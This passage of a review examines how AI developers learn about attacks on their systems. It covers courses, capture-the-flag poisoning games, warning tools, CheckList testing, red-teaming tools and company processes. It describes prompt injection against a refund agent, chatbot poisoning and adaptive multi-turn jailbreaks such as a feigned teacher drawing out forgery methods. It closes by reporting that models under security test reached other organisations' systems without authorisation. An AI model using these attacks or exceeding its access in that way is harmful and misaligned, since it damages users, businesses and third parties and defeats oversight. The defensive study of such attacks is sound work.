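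Such exercises should help most with knowledge, recognition and assessment. They are less likely to help with action, because a lab doesn't reproduce commercial pressures, such as a product manager having already promised customers instant refunds.

### The SecureAI courses

In *SecureAI*, Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues (2026) describe two evening courses for people who work with AI. The first had 12 workshops, one every two weeks from May to October 2024. The second covered the same subjects in six weekly workshops in January and February 2025, with some lectures recorded in advance. Each workshop was an hour of teaching by experts from companies and universities, followed by an hour in the lab.

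In one lab, participants had full access to a model, attacked it with the fast gradient sign method and two stronger attacks, and then tried defences such as adversarial training. In another, they saw only the model's outputs. Other labs covered privacy, bias, access controls and the monitoring of released models. Reliability got less attention, although one lab taught participants to remove noise from inputs and to adapt a model to a new kind of data, which helps with distribution shift.

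The first course enrolled 26 people and the second 30, for a total of 56, although the abstract gives 78. Only five people (19%) finished the first course and 11 (37%) the second. Nazari and colleagues conclude that the shorter format has a better completion rate. That is plausible, since six weeks of evening classes are easier to fit around a job than six months, but the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24). The groups also had different backgrounds, as 58% of the first worked in industry and 60% of the second came from academia.

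An evaluator who attended every session of the second course found that participants were unprepared for the lab tools in the first two weeks. Some did not know how to unzip a file, and one complained of having to pay for computing power. The five people who rated the course afterwards gave the clarity of the lab assignments an average of 2.8 out of 5, and two of them gave it the lowest score. Lectures averaged 3.2. The trouble with the labs is a serious weakness in a course built around practical work, because someone who spends the hour getting the software to run learns little about attacks. Nazari and colleagues suggest testing applicants' skills beforehand or adding an introductory module.

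### Did the participants learn anything?

Before the second course, 19 people answered 15 questions about AI security and got 20% right on average. Afterwards, five people answered them and got 56% right. Nazari and colleagues say both formats "achieved significant learning outcomes".

The paper reports no test of statistical significance, and neither course had a comparison group. For the first course, the evidence on knowledge comes from two people who completed the final survey. Each got 24 of 30 questions right, but the paper gives no earlier scores for comparison. It therefore can't show that the first course taught them anything, or that the shorter course taught as much as the longer one.

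The result for the second course depends heavily on two high scorers. The five final scores were 14, 12, 7, 6 and 3 out of 15, so three people got fewer than half the questions right. Two of the five said they assessed threats to AI systems several times a week at work. The paper doesn't say whether these were the two high scorers, but if they were, they may have known most of the answers before the course began.

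The published averages could have occurred even if nobody learned anything. A mean of 20% among 19 people is about 57 correct answers. The final five participants gave 42 correct answers in total. If they had given the same 42 at the start, the other 14 people would have shared the remaining 15, which also fits the reported median of two correct answers per person. Some participants probably did learn something in six weeks, but the rise from 20% to 56% doesn't measure how much, because it compares different groups of people.

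Nazari and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and the short follow-up, but they don't list drop-out or the missing comparison group among the limitations. They also write in the abstract that participants became better at finding vulnerabilities and putting security measures in place. The paper reports an evaluator's observations of the labs but no measurement of either skill.

Trial organisers would have to enrol about 245 developers per group, at the shorter course's completion rate, to finish with the 90 per group used in the earlier example.

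### A capture-the-flag game

Games may hold people's attention better than evening classes. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players break into a practice system to find a hidden string, the "flag". Kakkad and colleagues wrote two such challenges for picoCTF, an educational website, and tried them on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts" and paid each student $50 for an hour. Fourteen had played such games before, and ten specialised in information security while only two specialised in AI.

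In the first challenge, the player trains a bakery's text classifier by typing in sentences about its products. The flag appears once the classifier is more than 80% confident on all six test sentences. Twelve students solved it within the 15 minutes allowed. The challenge shows, without involving an attack, that a model can learn from whatever users type. A player has to understand this before trying to poison a model.

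In the second challenge, the player attacks the bakery's new chatbot, which learns from its conversations. The player has to feed it misleading text until it mistakes the best-selling cookie for another product. None of the students managed this in 15 minutes, but about half of them said the time was sufficient, so the main obstacle may have been not knowing how to begin. Kakkad and colleagues plan to add hints and challenges of intermediate difficulty.

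Students can learn from a challenge they fail, but they may learn the wrong thing. A developer who spends 15 minutes failing to poison a chatbot could conclude that poisoning is difficult and that her own system is safe, even though a real attacker could keep trying for weeks. A teacher should at least demonstrate the solution afterwards.

The students also rated four statements before and after playing, but Kakkad and colleagues describe only the direction of the changes. Afterwards, more students rejected the claim that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more agreed that these games are a good way to learn about subjects such as machine learning. Interest in machine learning stayed the same, while agreement that the games are good for learning security fell slightly. These answers are weak evidence of learning, since the students had just spent half an hour on a game that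 connected machine learning and security and could probably guess what the researchers hoped for. The questionnaire also asked whether the challenges had improved the students' knowledge of attacks on models, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

Kakkad and colleagues report a correlation between students' field of study and whether they liked these games as a way to learn (p = 0.006). They made the same mistake as in their survey of professionals, and the full Fisher's exact test on their published table gives a p-value of about 0.07. In any case, liking a game doesn't show that the player learned from it.

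### Learning from real failures

Developers can also study past failures. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, tried this in the first class of an elective graduate course on AI and society. They believe that developers repeat old failures partly because they haven't heard of them. Engineering students have long studied disasters such as the Chernobyl explosion for similar reasons.

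Each student looked through ten incidents in the database, chose one, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened in the end. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Before the 80-minute class and again within three days after it, students said which value was most urgent for the responsible use of AI. Thirty students answered both times.

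| Most urgent value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

Safety and accountability gained three students each. These gains could be due to chance (two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34), and the study had no comparison group. Feffer and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from such a small sample, but they write in their abstract that the database "instills" a sense of urgency. Two thirds of the students said the exercise made them more motivated to take the course. Two of the three researchers taught that course, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

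The method seems better suited to reliability than to attacks. Most of the incidents students picked were malfunctions or biased results, such as a car accident or a phone that unlocked for the wrong person, and only one student described an incident as an adversarial attack. Their education may also have left out this subject. Most had learned about exciting uses of AI from courses and research, but about worrying ones mainly from social media and personal experience. Before the class, none named safety as a topic they wanted to learn.

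The students read about failures but didn't learn how to prevent them. One student wanted experts to promote these values but added, "I'm not sure how developers may be able to do so." A teacher could follow each incident with a test for developers to run on their own systems. For example, after reading about the New York chatbot that gave business owners illegal advice, the shop's developer could ask her own agent 20 questions about refunds, five times each, and count the answers that contradict the returns policy or each other.

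### Measuring what people do after a lesson

Two studies of ordinary software security suggest better ways to evaluate courses for AI developers. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026), a language model inserts security flaws into code to create a teaching example for each student. The study had a control condition and surveyed 71 students. Students found the personalised examples more engaging and felt they learned more, but few of the quantitative differences were statistically significant. The paper notes that such results are common after a single short lesson. Students may also have enjoyed the examples more without learning more from them, and a study of one lesson can't distinguish between these explanations.

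*Aware but Unprepared* (2025) measures behaviour more directly. Students get programming tasks and an AI assistant, but aren't told that it has been poisoned to suggest insecure code. They can accept, change or reject its suggestions, and an editor plug-in records what they do. Because nobody asks them to look for flaws, the exercise measures whether they are careful without a reminder.

A course for AI developers could end in a similar way. A few weeks after the last class, each participant would connect an agent to a new set of documents, one of which contains a planted instruction. The organisers would count how many participants test for planted instructions, and compare the result with that of developers still waiting to take the course.

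### What a large trial of phishing training found

The eight-month phishing experiment by Ho and colleagues was far larger than these studies and measured what people did in their normal work. The researchers analysed data on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, whom the organisation had randomly divided into five groups of about 3,950. Every month, each employee received a fake phishing email. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had fallen for. In the fifth group, the link led to an ordinary error page.

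Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The difference was statistically significant because the sample was so large, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, compared with almost 31% for a supposed change to the vacation policy. Without an untrained group, an organisation that sent the vacation email first and the password email later could have wrongly credited its training with a large drop in clicks. The same mistake could happen in a course for AI developers if the first test uses a harder attack than the last.

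Employees also had to complete a general security course every year. Those who had finished it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before, even people who were more than a year out of date. Earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes rose after training and fell back within four or five months. A course can therefore raise test scores for a while without changing how people behave.

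One result seems to favour active exercises. Among people assigned interactive pages, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who hadn't. This may be because conscientious employees were more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, since people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But finishing an interactive page meant answering every question, while finishing a static one only meant clicking a button, so the people who finished interactive pages were probably more conscientious. In the randomised comparison, no type of training was consistently the best.

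### Would developers respond the same way?

Some of the reasons phishing training had so little effect also apply to developers. Security is a secondary task for most of them, as it is for nurses and accountants. In the hospital study, more than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and a compulsory web page about prompt injection would probably get as little attention. People who volunteer for a two-hour lab are more interested, but most of the SecureAI participants still dropped out.

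But developers have a different task. A hospital employee has to recognise each fake email within seconds, and an attacker needs only one person to make a mistake. Suppose an attacker writes to 50 people, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%, and training that cuts each person's chance to 8.3% lowers it only to 98.7%. A developer can take her time, ask for help and run tests. If she applies one lesson by limiting the refunds her agent can pay, the limit covers every later email, even after she has forgotten the course. A small change in what developers do could therefore matter much more than a small change in how often employees click.

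However, the shop's developer may need her manager's approval to set a refund limit, whereas anyone can ignore an email without permission. Training whole teams, including the product manager, might help, as might having them work on their own system in class. The team would then finish with test results that somebody has to deal with, and the person who can approve the fix would have seen the attack succeed.

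## Do tools used during development make weaknesses visible?

Developers use their programming tools every day, while they might attend a course once a year. These tools can draw attention to risks by displaying notices, such as a warning beside the prompt a developer is writing, or by running tests that try to make her system fail. A notice describes what could go wrong, and she has to decide whether it applies to her. A failed test is harder to dismiss because the failure has already happened in her system, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

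### How Farsight warns people who write prompts

Many people now build AI applications by writing a prompt for an existing language model, and some have no training in machine learning. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that sits beside the prompt editor and warns prompt writers about possible harms. The researchers first showed early designs to ten Google employees. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did.

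Farsight searches for news reports about AI failures that resemble a user's prompt. A language model turns the prompt and each of about 3,500 reports from the AI Incident Database into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. Farsight then scores how similar each report is to the prompt. It labels reports that score above 0.69 "remotely relevant" and those above 0.75 "moderately relevant". A symbol above the editor shows the number of reports in each category, in orange and red.

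These thresholds come from scoring 1,000 real prompts. The closest report scored below 0.69 for 20% of them and below 0.75 for 70%, so about 30% of similar prompts will get a red number. A red number means that a prompt resembles reported failures more closely than most prompts do, not that it is dangerous. A short prompt for the shop's agent would probably match stories about customer-service chatbots, whether the agent can pay refunds or only quote opening hours.

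Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with headlines of the closest reports and some possible uses of the application, each with a harm that could follow. A language model writes the uses and harms, and sorts the uses into intended, high-stakes and misuse. The user can then open a tree diagram that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people each use affects, and then to possible harms. She can edit or delete any part of the tree, add her own ideas and rate how severe each harm is. A reduced version, Farsight Lite, has the symbol and the sidebar but no tree.

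### What changed after people used Farsight

The researchers recruited 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers, and randomly assigned seven to each of six conditions, subject to how much time people had. Participants first spent ten minutes listing possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then spent 25 minutes on a classifier for toxic comments, using one of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on harm modelling with a published list of harm types. After that, they spent ten minutes on an article summariser, again without help. In four of the six conditions, participants then tried a second aid on a maths tutor to compare it with the first.

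Fourteen people used each aid before the second unaided task. In that task, Farsight users listed an average of 2.42 more harms than they had at the start, Farsight Lite users listed 3.00 more, and guide users listed 0.14 fewer. This evaluation measured what people could do without the tool afterwards, whereas most evaluations of responsible-AI tools mainly assess whether people find them usable.

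The article summariser always came second and may have been an easier subject, but that would have helped the guide's users too. Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero instead of comparing the groups. Still, the gap of about 2.6 harms between Farsight and the guide is unlikely to be due to chance if the guide's users varied roughly as much as the others. Fatigue may explain part of the gap, because three of the guide's users listed fewer harms the second time, and the researchers suspect that the guide had tired them out.

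The tree diagram seems to have added little. The Farsight paper describes the full version as more effective than Farsight Lite on all measures, but Lite users gained more in the unaided task.

Participants also found about four more harms with either version than with the guide. This is weaker evidence because the count includes harms that the language model wrote and participants chose to keep.

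A longer list is only useful if the extra harms matter. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of the harms, with three raters for each harm. None of the aids significantly changed the average likelihood or severity. But the raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. These ratings are too inconsistent to show whether the additional harms were worth knowing about.

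Participants also did the second unaided task right after using the tool for the first time, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, or whether people start ignoring the symbol after a month of daily use. Several participants complained that Farsight raised problems without suggesting what to do about them. One felt anxious about misuse they couldn't prevent. Another warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", which a stream of problems they can't fix might use up. After the study, the researchers added links to safety resources, which appear when a user exports the list.

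### How much of this concerned attacks or malfunctions?

Wang and colleagues do not report how many harms involved attacks or malfunctions, but they describe how participants came up with their lists. Before using an aid, most started from ways the feature could fail, such as a wrong summary, an invented fact or insecure data storage. Afterwards, more started from who might use the feature and whom it might affect. This helps developers think of people they had overlooked, but it helps less with prompt injection, which they can find only by asking how text reaches the model.

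The paper's example of Farsight's output, a list of 90 harms for the toxic-comment classifier, supports the same conclusion. Many of the harms follow from classification errors, such as a company treating a polite customer as abusive. Four involve insurgents or scammers writing text that the classifier fails to flag, which is close to evasion. None involves someone adding an instruction to a comment that tells the model to label it harmless, although the classifier is just a prompt with the comment placed at the end. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, generated the list, and a newer model might well include this attack.

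Users also have to connect a warning to their own work. For the same toxicity classifier, Farsight often displayed a report about bias in sentiment analysis tools, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. Some participants quickly saw that the classifier could have the same problem, while others passed over the report.

### Notices tied to a particular decision

A notice may work better if it responds to something the developer has just done. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison et al., 2024) describes an extension for notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code in small pieces. The extension tracks data through the code and displays a notice when, for example, a column has many missing values or the data scientist trains a model on a protected characteristic such as race.

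In an online experiment, 51 data scientists built models for loan decisions. Some received notices throughout, some only at the end, and some not at all. The notices led participants to deal with missing data, avoid using protected characteristics as predictors, and reduce differences in the model's performance between groups. Participants who received notices were also more sceptical of their models.

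The experiment concerned bias, not attacks, and had only about 17 people per group. But it measured what people did to a model, whereas the Farsight study measured what they could list. Missing data is also a reliability problem, since a model can behave unpredictably on incomplete records. A similar extension for agents could show a notice whenever a developer connects text from outsiders to a tool that spends money. At the shop, the notice would appear on the day she gives the agent access to both the inbox and the payment system, when a limit on refunds is still easy to add.

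*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues planted insecure code in ChatGPT's answers to developers. The developers often trusted the code without checking it, but security reminders and guidelines made them less likely to use it.

### Developers who knew that security would be judged

A reminder can also be too general to change much. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one Java programming task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and another without AI. The researchers varied the order and told everyone beforehand that the code would be judged for security as well as for whether it worked. The tasks concerned ordinary software security and did not involve attacks on AI models.

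One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to use OAuth, which lets an application read someone's Gmail without knowing the password. Copilot made the developers faster and, on the harder OAuth task, more successful. Everyone's code worked for the encrypted connection, and Copilot cut the average time from 26 minutes to 14. For OAuth, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

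None of the code was fully secure, with or without Copilot. This was a strict standard, since one omission was enough to fail, but some omissions were serious. Nobody's code checked that the server's certificate, which proves its identity, matched the server it was contacting, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. Eighteen of the 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version.

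Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. The other two raised the subject deliberately. One asked Copilot to review working code for security and received sensible advice about storing credentials, but didn't follow it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and still got code with three security flaws, including a setting that accepted any certificate. Copilot fixed that flaw when the developer then asked it to check the code.

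Mousavi and colleagues then added a similar request of their own to the 38 conversations they still had, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it based on security best practices. For the encrypted connection, Copilot fixed the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and the missing certificate check in 42%. It did much worse on OAuth, where it recommended storing secrets more safely but didn't mention three of the other flaws. The developers' version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model, so a current assistant may find more.

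Most developers also remained confident. After each task, they rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. Only four of the 44 disagreed for the encrypted connection task, and seven for the OAuth task.

Every participant was reminded about security, so the study can't show how much the reminder helped. It shows that developers can know security matters, have a tool that would fix some flaws on request, and still not ask it to. A programming tool could send that request automatically after each piece of generated code. This would catch some flaws without relying on developers to remember, but they would still have to act on any advice the assistant doesn't apply itself.

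### Concern that does not reach the prompt

Bappy and colleagues saw much the same pattern. They interviewed 15 software engineers about security and AI assistants, and 14 of them then did a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. None of the task descriptions mentioned security.

Although most of the engineers had just said that they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, only two found security problems that weren't pointed out in the task. One noticed that the assistant's code for editing a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a way to overload the system that he hadn't considered. The paper is inconsistent about the first prompts. In one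 passage, none of the 14 engineers mentioned security in theirs, while in another the number is 12 of 14.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that coding assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Several engineers described this shift in their own work. One said he had become lazy and no longer read the code line by line. But nobody did the tasks without AI, so the study can't show that the assistants caused the change. The engineers may also have taken less care in an unpaid exercise than they would on a real project. One was satisfied with his result in the exercise but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it at work.

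The engineers who started their careers before AI assistants did no better than the others, though 14 people are too few to rule out a difference. The two who found problems both had a habit of questioning code that already worked. An AI developer who asks an assistant to connect an agent to the payment system needs the same habit.

### Building tests for reliability

A failing test may alert a developer to a weakness they forgot to ask about. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language-processing models. It borrows from ordinary software testing, in which developers check that each part of a program does what it should.

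The developer begins with a list of capabilities, such as handling negation, recognising names, tracking the order of events, and coping with typos. For each one, she can write three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one customer's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not move it the opposite way. For example, adding "and the zip is broken" to a complaint shouldn't make a model judge it more positive.

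Templates turn one idea into many test cases. The shop's developer could write "I'd like to return the {item} because {reason}" and supply 20 items and 10 reasons, which gives 200 emails. If every email the agent refuses mentions gift cards, she knows which customers it fails.

Ribeiro and colleagues found faults this way in commercial models. In one test, sentiment models should have classified sentences such as "I expected the food to be awful, but it wasn't" as positive or neutral. Microsoft's and Amazon's models failed every case, and Google's failed about 90%. The researchers also held a roughly five-hour session with the Microsoft team responsible for its model. The team had already tested the model extensively but still found new faults that it could act on.

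They then ran a small experiment with 18 people from industry and universities who had experience with language processing. Each had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. One group got no help, another got the list of capabilities, and a third got the list and the templates. The table shows averages per person. Participants rated the severity of each failure they found from 1 to 5, and the last row counts tests that revealed a failure rated 3 or higher.

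| | No help | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| More serious faults found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with both aids found almost three times as many faults as those with neither. The list alone produced most of that gain, raising the average from 2.2 to 5.5. Not knowing what to test seems to have held developers back more than the work of writing tests. This also gives some indirect support for threat catalogues, which provide developers with a similar list for attacks.

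With only six people per group, the averages are rough. The participants judged severity themselves, but someone who had written no tests also rated the faults and reached nearly the same totals. The experiment ended once participants had found the faults, so it measured recognition and assessment but not whether anyone would have fixed them. All the participants tested somebody else's model. Developers might look less hard for faults in their own models, or harder, because they know where to look.

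### Tools for testing attacks

Templates work well for failures without an attacker, because customers don't change their wording to get around a test. Other tools imitate attackers, who do. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM, collects attacks such as evasion and data poisoning, along with defences, for many kinds of model. NVIDIA maintains garak, a scanner that sends a language model many known attack prompts and checks the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on generative AI, including conversations in which one language model tries to manipulate another. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a framework for building repeatable security tests.

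| Tool | What the developer supplies | Main drawback, according to Lempinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ART | A trained model, usually with sample data, and settings for the attack | Hard to learn and to adapt |
| garak | A connection to the model and a choice of attacks | Relies heavily on fixed attacks and makes many errors |
| PyRIT | A connection, a goal for the attack, and often carefully written prompts | Takes much prompt writing and has no formal reports |
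| AVISE | A connection, attack scripts, a rule for what counts as success, and computing power for the helper models | Not assessed |

People presenting a rival tool selected these drawbacks, mostly from earlier reviews. The drawbacks are a reason to try a tool before relying on it, but not a basis for ranking the tools.

With all of these tools, the developer still has to do the work that requires understanding her own system. If the shop's developer connects a scanner directly to the laboratory's language model, the scanner might report that the model refuses to explain how to forge a passport. That result concerns the laboratory's work and doesn't show whether an email can trigger a refund. To find that out, she has to put the attacks into emails, run the whole agent with its tools and documents, and check the payment system afterwards. She also needs a copy of the system in which refunds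 aren't real, the laboratory's permission to send attacks to its model, and a budget for thousands of requests.

A tool is most useful to a team that has already made a threat model, because a team without one will probably test whatever the tool tests by default. The 25 attacks in AVISE's demonstration are all attempts to get a model to explain a crime, such as insurance fraud or drug smuggling. Such attacks matter for a general chatbot but are a minor concern for an agent whose main risk is that it can spend money.

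There is little evidence about who uses these tools. The developers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of none, although ART had existed for years. Deng and colleagues found that use has grown since then, but their finding concerns responsible-AI tools in general. Some large companies have dedicated red-teaming staff, so the person who runs a tool may not be the person who built the system. Lempinen and colleagues tested AVISE on nine language models but did not study developers using it. A trial like the one for CheckList, with attack tools in place of templates, would show whether these tools help ordinary developers find weaknesses they would otherwise miss.

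### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the developer sends 100 emails with planted instructions and the agent pays no refunds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of no successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 3%. So at 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

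Even an attack with a low success rate can work if the attacker keeps trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and over a 99% chance in 500. A developer who tries the same attack once has a 99% chance of seeing it fail. Lempinen and colleagues therefore let users of AVISE set how many times each test runs.

The attempts may also be less independent than they look. Replacing "Anna" with "Peter" in a malicious email creates another attempt but adds little information. If the developer made her 100 emails from five templates, and emails from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, she has learned little more than she would from five attempts. Zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

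An attacker who adapts can do better than any of these figures suggest. The attacks in AVISE's demonstration are multi-message conversations. For example, someone claiming to be a teacher worried about students forging passports asks for help preventing it, then gradually steers the model towards explaining how forgers work. The researchers ran each of the 25 conversations on nine models, both with a fixed script for the attacker's messages and with a second language model that could rewrite each message after the first in response to the target's last reply.

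The researchers then read the conversations themselves. By their count, 19 of the 225 fixed conversations (8%) had produced instructions that could help with a crime, compared with 108 of the 225 adapted ones (48%). (The paper's text gives 7% and 47%, but the figures here are based on its tables.) The difference was largest for three of Meta's Llama models. None of them produced such instructions in any of its 25 fixed conversations, but they did so in 16, 17 and 16 of the adapted ones.

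A developer who had run only the fixed scripts on one of these models would have seen no successes in 25 attempts. By the same calculation as before, she could have concluded that the true success rate was at most about 11%. That would have been a fair estimate for the kind of attack she had tried, but the confidence limit accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for a different kind of attacker. An attacker who responded to the model's answers succeeded about 65% of the time.

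### When the judge is wrong

The person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong. Reading hundreds of replies takes time, so many tools use a language model as the judge. AVISE's judge matched the researchers' verdicts on 92% of the adapted conversations, the figure given in the paper's abstract. On the fixed conversations, its accuracy was 79%. It reported 60 successful attacks there, but the researchers agreed with 16 of them, and it missed three others. A team that investigated all 60 would spend most of its time on false alarms and might start ignoring the reports.

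These errors can reverse a comparison. For the model Qwen 3.5, the judge counted five successes with fixed scripts and two with adapted ones, suggesting that adapting made the attacks weaker. In their own reading, the researchers counted one success with fixed scripts and three with adapted ones. These numbers are too small to measure the difference for this model, but a developer who trusted the automatic report would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which attacks to worry about.

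The shop's developer can avoid some of this. She can check the payment record, instead of asking a language model, to see whether a planted instruction led to a refund. To test for leaks, she can add an invented customer with a unique address to the test database and search the agent's outgoing messages for that address. The search could miss an address the agent reworded or split across two messages, so someone should also read a sample of the replies in which the search found nothing.

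## How do AI companies bring incidents and test results to their developers?

In a large AI company, the person who discovers a weakness often can't fix it. That person may be a member of a red team (people who test a system by trying to make it fail), an outside researcher, or an engineer on night duty who gets an alert. Companies use training, specialists in product teams, reports, reviews and release rules to pass this knowledge on to developers. Much of the evidence about these methods comes from what the companies write about themselves.

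### How the methods are meant to work at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's use of most of these methods. The broadest is a business conduct course that 99% of employees have completed and that includes responsible AI as a main topic. The hospital phishing trial gives reason to doubt that completing such a course changes behaviour. The course also can't cover prompt injection in much depth, because it is meant for everyone from engineers to salespeople.

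More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on threat modelling for agents, which covered risks such as an agent misusing its tools or gaining permissions it shouldn't have. The attendance figure doesn't show whether these engineers later found more threats in their own systems.

Microsoft also places "responsible AI champions" in its product groups to help teams apply company rules in their daily work. If the online shop had a champion, she could tell the developer of the refund agent to make a threat model while the design was still easy to change. Hardly any of the developers Mink and colleagues interviewed had a colleague like this. A champion probably achieves more if she has time for the role and the product manager has to listen to her.

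Pre-release reviews give specialists more power. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product and gets the requirements that apply to it, so developers who know little about security don't have to work them out themselves. More than 450 sensitive cases, such as systems that affect someone's access to healthcare, went to a separate team.

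One of these cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified prompt injection and poor accuracy among its main risks. The developers tested for both and changed the design so that the agent asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" but doesn't give a success rate for attacks. Its figures for the whole programme count the reviews but not the products that reviewers delayed or changed, which would be a better measure of the reviews' effect.

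The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Even if each had covered a different product or feature, the team would have tested only about 4% of the nearly 2,500 that exist. Most developers therefore depend on automated tests or tests by their own team.

Many software companies also offer rewards, often called bug bounties, to outsiders who report flaws. The payment gives the finder a reason to tell the company instead of selling or publishing the flaw. Someone then has to judge how serious the report is and pass it to the right developer. Microsoft has a severity scale for flaws in AI systems, and its Security Response Center handled over 11,000 submissions in 2025. In one case, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the logging, searched more than 90 million log entries,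 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Is red teaming for show?

A company can hire a red team, announce how many attacks the team tried, and release the product unchanged. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) warn that red teaming may sometimes be done more for show than to reduce risk. They point out that people in the field don't agree on what an AI red team should cover or how to judge its work.

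Majumdar and colleagues also think companies start red teaming too late. It began in the military as a way to challenge plans, but AI companies mostly use it on models they have already built. The researchers want it done at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the shop, an early red team could have asked whether the agent needs to pay refunds at all, which few managers would welcome being asked a week before launch.

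They answer the criticism that red teaming is for show by recommending that companies record each problem it finds, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix hasn't caused another problem. Without these steps, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They don't expect companies to fix every problem, but think a company should at least know which risks it is accepting.

Suppose a red team reports that 12 of 200 planted instructions made the shop's agent pay a refund. If the product manager can launch anyway, the developer may never get time to fix the agent. Requiring the launch to wait until the number falls below an agreed limit makes the fix part of the project. Majumdar and colleagues' argument for such release conditions is a good one, but it isn't based on an experiment. A release condition also gives the team a reason to dispute the findings, for instance by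 calling the 12 emails unrealistic, so someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should settle such disputes.

Red-team results can also be hard to use. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for attacking language models. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, and judged it by measures such as the attacks' success rate and variety. Nineteen worked only with single messages, which miss attacks that develop over a conversation.

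Measures like these help researchers compare models, but the shop's developer needs to know which part of her system let an attack through, and she can't learn that from a success rate. Several participants wanted to help fix weaknesses, and one was looking for methods that find and fix them together. Another disliked work that consisted of rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little technically. If other researchers share this view, developers may get many new attack methods but little help applying them to a particular product.

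The study provides little evidence about red teams inside companies, because 15 of the participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The researchers had invited 16 from industry. They also excluded projects on security exploits, so most of the participants' work involved getting models to produce harmful text.

### Warnings before the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models undergoing security tests had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The companies had reduced or removed the models' usual safeguards for these tests, which were supposed to run without internet access.

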